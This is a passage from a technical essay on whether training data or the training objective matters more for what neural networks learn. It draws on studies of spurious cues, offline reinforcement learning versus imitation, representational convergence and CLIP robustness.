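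In the table, the hard cases are the group with the lowest accuracy or, for the tissue scans, images from a hospital not in the training set.

| Dataset | Ordinary test, discriminative | Ordinary test, generative | Hard cases, discriminative | Hard cases, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| Hair color (CelebA) | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Tissue scans (Camelyon) | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
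| Satellite images (FMoW) | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |

Both kinds of classifier were trained on the same labeled images, but they used different networks. The diffusion model had 395 million weights, and the smallest discriminative network had 26 million. Li and colleagues found that larger discriminative networks did no better on Waterbirds. The diffusion model also used an image encoder pretrained on other images. With a simple encoder fitted only to the Waterbirds images, its accuracy on the hard cases fell to 61.7%, still almost twice the discriminative score. On the tissue scans, the simple encoder worked better than the pretrained one.

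The comparison on toxic comments is much closer to a controlled test. Li and colleagues trained the same next-token architecture with the label before or after the comment. When the label came last, the model learned to predict it from the comment, and accuracy on the hard cases was 35.7%. Also training the model to predict the comment's words made almost no difference (35.4%). When the label came first, the model had to predict the words from the label, and accuracy rose to 61.4%.

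The last two of these models learned from the same comments and labels. By the chain rule, their tasks were also equivalent in principle, so a perfect model of either kind would classify every comment identically. In practice, the label-first model scored 26 points higher on the hard cases. This gap resembles the way models trained on a fact in one order fail when tested on it in the other. But the label-first model was less accurate on the ordinary test, at 79.8% compared with 91.7% for the model that predicted the words and then the label.

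Li and colleagues argue that the gap arises because a discriminative classifier learns little more from typical examples once it has learned the cue. If the background alone lets it give the right label a probability of 0.99, the error signal for that photograph is only 0.01, so it learns little about the bird. A generative classifier still has to model the rest of the picture, including the beak and feathers. The researchers checked this on the comments by measuring gradients during training. The gradient from typical examples quickly vanished for the discriminative model but grew slightly for the generative model.

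A generative classifier learns the misleading cue too, so it also has to give the cue less weight. Li and colleagues studied this with a simple linear method that fits a bell curve to each class. Suppose the label is 1 or −1. The real feature equals the label plus noise with standard deviation 0.15, and the cue matches the label 90% of the time. The method weights each feature by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class:

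$$w_{\text{real}} = \frac{2}{0.15^2} \approx 88.9 \qquad\qquad w_{\text{cue}} = \frac{1.6}{0.36} \approx 4.4$$

When the two features disagree, the real one outweighs the cue by a wide margin. But if the real feature's noise rises to 0.6, its weight falls to 5.6, and the cue can often change the decision. In Li's experiments, the generative method did worse than the discriminative one at this noise level, so the generative method's advantage depends on the real feature being consistent.

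More data also reduced the gap. With the low noise level and over a thousand irrelevant features, the generative method ignored the cue after as few as 16 examples, while the discriminative method needed thousands to stop relying on it. This fits a version of the convergence form in which the dataset grows. The idea that a larger network is enough has less support, since larger networks didn't help on Waterbirds.

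### Imitating logs or learning from their rewards

Suppose a robot has reached the same fork 100 times. It went left 90 times, for a return (total reward) of 1 each time, and right 10 times, for a return of 5. Imitation learning, also called behavioral cloning, trains a new controller to predict the logged action. Averaged over the logs, its loss is

$$-0.9 \ln p(\text{left}) - 0.1 \ln p(\text{right})$$

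which is lowest when $p(\text{left}) = 0.9$. The imitator therefore goes left 90% of the time and earns 1.4 on average. Offline reinforcement learning uses the same logs to estimate the value of each action, which is 1 for left and 5 for right. It always goes right and earns 5. A million logs in the same proportions would change neither controller.

Both methods receive the same file, but imitation ignores the rewards in it and would learn exactly the same behavior without them. The value learner therefore arguably had more information. But the loss determines whether the rewards have any effect, so an auditor who had only a description of the file could not tell which way the robot will turn.

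Imitation can also use the rewards indirectly. A robot trained to copy only the best 10% of the logs would always go to the right. It would also do so if we labeled each log with its return during training and then asked for a return of 5. The "good" tag in conditional training works the same way.

Learning values is riskier with few examples, because a single lucky outcome can make an action look good. Cautious methods subtract a penalty from each action's value, and the penalty shrinks as the number of examples of that action, $n$, grows. With a penalty of $5/\sqrt{n}$, the value of going right falls from 5 to 3.4 and the value of going left falls from 1 to 0.5, so the robot still goes right. If going right appeared in only one of the 100 logs, its value would fall to 0 and the robot would go left.

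Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out limits on how far each method falls short of the best possible controller. Let $N$ be the number of logged steps, $S$ the number of situations and $H$ the effective length of the task. The coverage constant $C$ is 1 if the logs come from a perfect expert, and grows when the best actions are rare in them. At the fork it is 10, because the best controller goes right ten times as often as the logs do. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming that no attempt can earn more than 1 in total, the shortfall is at most

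$$(C-1)H + \frac{SH}{N} \;\;\text{(imitation)} \qquad\qquad \sqrt{\frac{C S H}{N}} + \frac{C S H}{N} \;\;\text{(cautious offline learning)}$$

More logs shrink every term except the first one for imitation, which comes from copying imperfect behavior. When the logs come from a perfect expert, that term is zero, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can do better than imitation without further assumptions. Offline reinforcement learning can do better than imitation even with near-expert logs if the robot starts from different places than the expert did, or if only a few moments in the task require a precise action.

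Their experiments compared the two methods on the same expert logs, using success rates averaged over three random seeds:

| Task | Imitation | Offline learning, untuned | Offline learning, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 53.2% | 20.8% | 55.9% |
| Medium maze, varied starting points | 55.2% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| Large maze | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robot arm: open and grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% |
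| Robot hand: open a door | 86.3% | 70.3% | 79.1% |

Tuning meant adjusting the network to prevent overfitting or underfitting, without any new trials. In the medium maze with a single starting point, it raised offline learning's success rate by 35 points, after which the two methods differed by less than 3 points. Without tuning, imitation would have appeared far better. Kumar and colleagues also reported imitation's best result from any point in training, which favored imitation.

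The better loss can also depend on which logs are available. When Kumar and colleagues gave offline learning an equal number of logs from a noisy version of the robot-arm expert, its success rate on the open-and-grasp task rose from 51.9% to 92.4%. A value learner can learn what to avoid from failed attempts, whereas an imitator copies them, so the quality of a dataset depends partly on the loss.

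Later methods often combine the two objectives. *Expert or not?* (2025) describes one that trains a controller $\pi$ to maximize

$$\lambda\,Q(s, \pi(s)) - (\pi(s) - a)^2$$

where $Q$ is the estimated value of the controller's action in situation $s$, $a$ is the logged action, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. At the fork, let left be −1 and right be 1, and let the estimated value rise in a straight line from 1 to 5 between them. The best action is then $\lambda - 0.8$. With $\lambda = 0$, the controller outputs −0.8, the average of the logged actions, and with $\lambda = 1.8$ it goes fully right. The same logs can thus produce any steering angle in between.

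Imitation remains the standard baseline. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if a sophisticated offline method can't beat it, the dataset may not contain enough information for reliable improvement, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates. Either could explain the result in the large maze, where offline learning stayed at zero even after tuning.

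## Evidence that data matter more than the objective

Experiments designed to compare two objectives usually find some difference between them. But studies that also change the data or survey many finished models often find that the objective makes little difference. These studies are the best support for Betker's view that models trained on the same dataset learn the same thing.

### Networks that agree more as they improve

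*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a single representation of the world, whatever their objective, architecture or type of data. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real objects, with pictures and texts as the shadows in this case.

To measure agreement, the researchers gave two networks the same $n$ items. For each item $i$, they listed the $k$ other items that each network represented most similarly. If the lists are $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, the alignment score is the average share of entries in common:

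$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, objective and training data. Models that did well on a wide range of image tasks were more alike in which photographs of places they represented as similar than weaker models were. The paper then tested vision models on Wikipedia images and language models on the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely the similarities it represented among captions matched those the vision models represented among the images.

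The highest agreement between language and vision was about 0.16. With $k = 10$, that means fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbors matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is weak alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to learn similar representations. Few representations serve many tasks at once, so training on more tasks leaves fewer to choose from. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation. Networks also tend toward simple solutions over complicated ones that fit equally well. The argument about larger networks applies across objectives only if the objectives "share similar minimizers", and contrastive and reconstruction objectives often don't.

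Huh and colleagues also derive a common endpoint for one family of contrastive networks, which learn whether two observations $a$ and $b$ occurred close together. Under mild conditions, the best representation $f$ satisfies

$$\langle f(a), f(b) \rangle = \ln \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)} + c$$

where $P(a \mid b)$ is the probability of observing $a$ near $b$, and $c$ is a constant. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, pictures would occur together exactly as often as their descriptions do. A network trained on pictures and one trained on descriptions would then learn the same similarities. This derivation changes the type of data but keeps the objective fixed, so it doesn't show that different objectives converge.

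The hypothesis is also weak support for the claim that data matter more than the objective. If networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text arrive at the same representation, the choice of dataset, like the choice of objective, eventually stops mattering.

### Different photographs, nearly the same faces

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) give the most striking example of convergence in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained pairs of diffusion models on non-overlapping sets of celebrity photographs, then started both models in each pair from the same random noise and compared the faces they generated.

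When trained on 100 images or fewer, each of the two models reproduced pictures from its own training set. With 100,000 images each, the models generated nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any of their training images. So at that size, the output depended on the distribution the photographs came from and hardly at all on which photographs were in each set.

Theory predicts this kind of agreement for their loss. The network $f_\theta$ receives an image with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and has to recover the clean image, with squared error as the loss. The best possible denoiser $f^*$ outputs the average of all the clean images that could lie behind the noisy one. If $\text{MSE}$ is the expected squared error, then

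$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_\theta) \le \int_0^\infty \big[\text{MSE}(f_\theta, \sigma^2) - \text{MSE}(f^*, \sigma^2)\big]\,\sigma^{-3}\,d\sigma$$

A network that denoises almost perfectly at every noise level generates images from almost the right distribution, so two such networks must produce nearly the same results.

But both models in each pair had the same loss and architecture, so the experiment can't show that the objective doesn't matter. Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the networks' ability to learn faces from so few images to their built-in biases. When the researchers rearranged the pixels of every face in the same way, the networks denoised much worse, although the rearranged images contained the same information.

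They also trained a network on 100,000 images of disks that varied only in position, size and brightness. The best denoiser for faint noise would keep only those kinds of variation, but the network also kept wave-like patterns. Two networks can therefore agree because they share an architecture, even when neither has matched the data exactly.

### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, loses unusually little accuracy on unfamiliar images. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, its accuracy drops by about 6 percentage points, compared with about 12 for most ImageNet classifiers. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible reasons: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the wording used at test time and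 the contrastive loss.

More accurate models usually do better on unfamiliar images too, and the researchers corrected for this with a measure called effective robustness. Let $\beta(a)$ be the typical score on the unfamiliar images for ImageNet-trained models whose ImageNet accuracy is $a$. A model's effective robustness is

$$\rho = a_{\text{unfamiliar}} - \beta(a_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

For example, if models with 75% on ImageNet typically score 63% on ImageNetV2, one that scores 69% has an effective robustness of 6 points.

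Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They trained one image encoder with a contrastive loss on the photographs and their text, and another with a classification loss on the same photographs and their labels. The contrastive model was no more robust than the classifier, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP. Models trained contrastively on ImageNet without text also had little or no effective robustness. Models trained on YFCC, a more varied collection of Flickr photographs, were consistently more robust than models trained on ImageNet. Dataset size doesn't explain this difference, because earlier work found that training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

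The researchers also trained a model on YFCC using almost no language. They first trained it on the images alone with SimCLR, then as a classifier on the 11% of photographs whose text contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unfamiliar test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP.

This is strong evidence that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images and not from its captions. The evidence about the loss is weaker, because both robust YFCC models, CLIP and SimCLR, were trained with contrastive losses, and a classifier trained on YFCC from scratch was too inaccurate for a useful comparison.

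The text also mattered more than the loss for ordinary accuracy, which effective robustness controls for. When trained on the 463,622 photographs, the contrastive model scored 31.5% with the Flickr text and 50.5% with captions that only named the class. The classifier, trained with the same class names as labels, scored 48.7%.

### Image-only training on CLIP's images

Researchers often connect a vision model to a language model and ask questions about pictures. Vision models trained on images alone used to do much worse at this than CLIP. CLIP had trained on far more images and had also learned from language, and many people thought the language explained the gap. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of model on the same 2 billion web images, at sizes from 1 to 7 billion weights. CLIP also received the captions. Most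 of the image-only models used DINOv2's training method.

Averaged over 16 sets of questions, CLIP was ahead at the smaller sizes but stopped improving at about 3 billion weights. The image-only models kept improving and overtook CLIP at 5 billion. The researchers also tried selecting the training images at a size of 2 billion weights:

| Method | Training images | Average score | Text and charts | Mainly visual questions |
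|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All, with captions | 53.0 | 36.1 | 55.0 |
| DINOv2 | All | 50.8 | 26.8 | 56.4 |
| DINOv2 | The 50.3% that contain text | 53.4 | 33.2 | 55.6 |
| DINOv2 | The 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 53.7 | 40.4 | 56.2 |

On questions about text and charts, switching from CLIP to DINOv2's method lowered scores by 9.3 points, while selecting the training images raised them by 13.6, so the data mattered more than the objective here. However, Fan and colleagues selected images to suit the questions, and they didn't train CLIP on the selected images.

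The image-only models and CLIP had similar average scores, but on mainly visual questions the image-only models' lead grew with model size. The objective also mattered among the image-only models. Masked autoencoders trained on the same images did better than models trained with DINOv2's method on text and charts at every size tested, but worse on the other kinds of question.

In a smaller experiment, *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained CLIP and DINO on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and number of passes. The first five rows of the table give accuracy with a linear probe. The last row gives results with each model connected to a language model.

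| Test | CLIP | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 65.8% | 66.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| Flower species | 78.7% | 80.7% |
| Bird species | 52.3% | 43.0% |
| Car models | 74.7% | 54.1% |
| Questions about text in images | 47.5% | 40.0% |

Both models lost about 13 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which agrees with Fang's result on robustness. But their scores on identifying car models differ by 21 points, so the two ImageNet tests alone are not enough to conclude that the objective makes no difference.

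The data explain part of this gap, because a caption can name the car and DINO never saw the captions. When Liu and colleagues kept the captions but replaced CLIP's loss with a similar contrastive loss, the average score on 20 sets of questions fell only from 41.4% to 40.8%. Training a model to write the captions is a much bigger change, and when Tschannen and colleagues trained a contrastive model and a captioner on the same captions, the two differed greatly in sensitivity to word order.

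### What shifts a language model's test loss

For text, the most systematic evidence comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues. They changed one ingredient of training at a time and compared each model's loss on general text, $L_{\text{text}}$, with its loss on tests such as commonsense and science questions, $L_{\text{test}}$. The results followed curves of the form

$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

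where $E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{test}}$ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given dataset can reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted numbers.

Switching the training text among three large collections (FineWeb-Edu, C4 and The Pile) moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from The Pile shifted it slightly. Replacing a transformer (Llama) with Mamba hardly moved the curve. Changing the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) had only a minor effect, and changing model size or optimizer settings had little or no effect. Two models trained on the same text to the same loss should therefore have similar test losses, even if one is a Llama model and the other a Mamba model.

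This is good evidence that data matter more than architecture, but only for next-token models. The test loss was also a next-token loss, computed on the correct answer after the question. An average of such losses could miss a specific failure, such as being unable to answer reversed questions.

### Whether the objective or the data explains the similarity

These studies varied the data more widely than the objective. Kadkhodaie's and Mayilvahanan's teams each used a single type of loss. Fang's, Fan's and Liu's teams compared objectives, but many of those comparisons also changed whether the model had text to learn from. Huh's 78 vision models differed in objective, data and architecture at once.

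Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, investigated which of these factors matters. They used CKA to measure how similar each pair of 64 vision models was on 23 sets of images, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one set were also most alike on another. The correlation between image sets averaged 0.76, so the pattern mostly carried over.

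The training objective had the most influence on whether the similarity between two models carried over from one dataset to another. Similarity was most consistent among models trained on images alone, and least consistent between classifiers and models trained on images with text. Model size made some difference, and architecture made little. Two models that are alike on photographs of places may therefore not be alike on medical scans, especially if one is a classifier and the other learned from captions.

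The title overstates the evidence, because these models' objectives also varied along with their training data. Only models trained on images with text had used the largest datasets, and none of those models had trained on ImageNet. Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also found that training on less varied images noticeably affected consistency. Their result therefore doesn't establish that the objective matters more than the data.

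### Two critiques of the convergence measure

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. With $n$ test items, two unrelated sets of random vectors with $d_x$ and $d_y$ independent entries of variance 1 have a sample covariance matrix $C$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|C\|_F^2 = \frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

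where $\|C\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. This is not zero, and it grows with the length of the vectors. If the vectors are as long as the number of items, pure noise gets a linear CKA score of about 0.5. Deeper networks have a further advantage, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and more layers provide more chances for a lucky match.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which image, recomputed the score many times, and counted only similarity above the level expected by chance. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart the items are.

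Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that even this agreement is coarse. Huh and colleagues used only 1,024 images, so the ten nearest neighbors were the closest 1% of the collection. Two networks may pick the same neighbor simply because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, a vision network might match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language network matches the photograph's caption with the caption of another car of the same model.

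When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million images, agreement between a vision and a language model on the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but agreement on the nearest 1% stayed stable. Pairs of models with the same type of input, such as DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

Missing detail in the captions doesn't fully explain the lower agreement between language and vision models either. On ImageNet photographs, longer captions raised agreement only up to 100–250 words, and it remained well below the agreement between two vision models. The tendency for more capable language models to align more closely with vision models has also weakened. When ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, recent language models that beat the best one in Huh's study aligned less closely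 with vision models than the earlier trend predicted. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by tests closer to next-word prediction.

These results count against the Platonic hypothesis but partly support the data-dominance claim. DINOv2 and CLIP have different objectives, yet they share over a third of their nearest neighbors among millions of images. Switching from images to text leaves almost no agreement at that level of detail. But that switch changes the data far more than most builders would consider, and DINOv2 and CLIP also trained on different images.

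### Similar representations and different behavior

Even a high similarity score doesn't guarantee similar behavior. Consider again an image with a strong nuisance (background brightness, variance 9) and a weak signal (the object, variance 1). Suppose one network represents both and another represents only the brightness. Their linear CKA is

$$\frac{9^2}{\sqrt{9^2 + 1^2}\;\sqrt{9^2}} \approx 0.99$$

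yet only the network that represents both can identify the object. CKA gives most weight to the features that vary most, and a task may depend on one that varies little.

Networks can also behave alike while representing their inputs differently. Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of models in which both were accurate on ImageNet but their representations were dissimilar. On narrower datasets, such as images of flowers, models with similar representations usually had similar accuracy. They suggest that models can recognize objects in varied photographs in several good ways, but need particular features to tell closely related classes apart.

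Model outputs are therefore more relevant evidence for judging whether data matter more than the objective. This evidence includes the matching faces in Kadkhodaie's experiment and the large differences in reverse recall between models fine-tuned on the same facts with different losses.

### When to expect convergence

The decomposition of the next-token loss shows when such differences are possible. Suppose a model's expected loss on whole texts is $\varepsilon$ above the entropy of the data. The chain rule splits this excess into a sum over every context $c$ that can begin a text:

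$$\varepsilon = \sum_c P(c)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that a text begins with $c$. No term is negative, so for any single context

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid c) \,\|\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid c)\big) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{P(c)}$$

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the divergence is at most 0.1 for a context that begins one text in ten, so any two models with this loss must make similar predictions there. For a context that begins one text in a million, the limit is 10,000, which is no real constraint. The divergence has no limit for a prompt that never begins a text, such as a description on its own in the example of networks P and Q.

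Two models trained on the same data with different objectives should therefore behave alike if three conditions hold:

1. Both losses are lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the data. Next-token prediction and uniform-rate masking meet this condition, unlike contrastive and reconstruction objectives for images.
2. Both models come close to that minimum, which takes ample data, enough capacity and a training process that finds the solution. On the star graphs, next-token models failed even with 100 million fresh examples.
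3. The tests resemble common training contexts, which a question that reverses an obscure fact may not.

The face generators met all three conditions, but they also shared a loss. Masked and next-token models trained on the same text meet the first condition but may still differ on rare prompts. A masked model's excess loss comes from errors on texts with blanks, while a next-token model's comes from errors on the beginnings of texts, so an equally small excess loss limits different errors in each model. More text and larger networks can lower $\varepsilon$, and a broader dataset can cover missing contexts.
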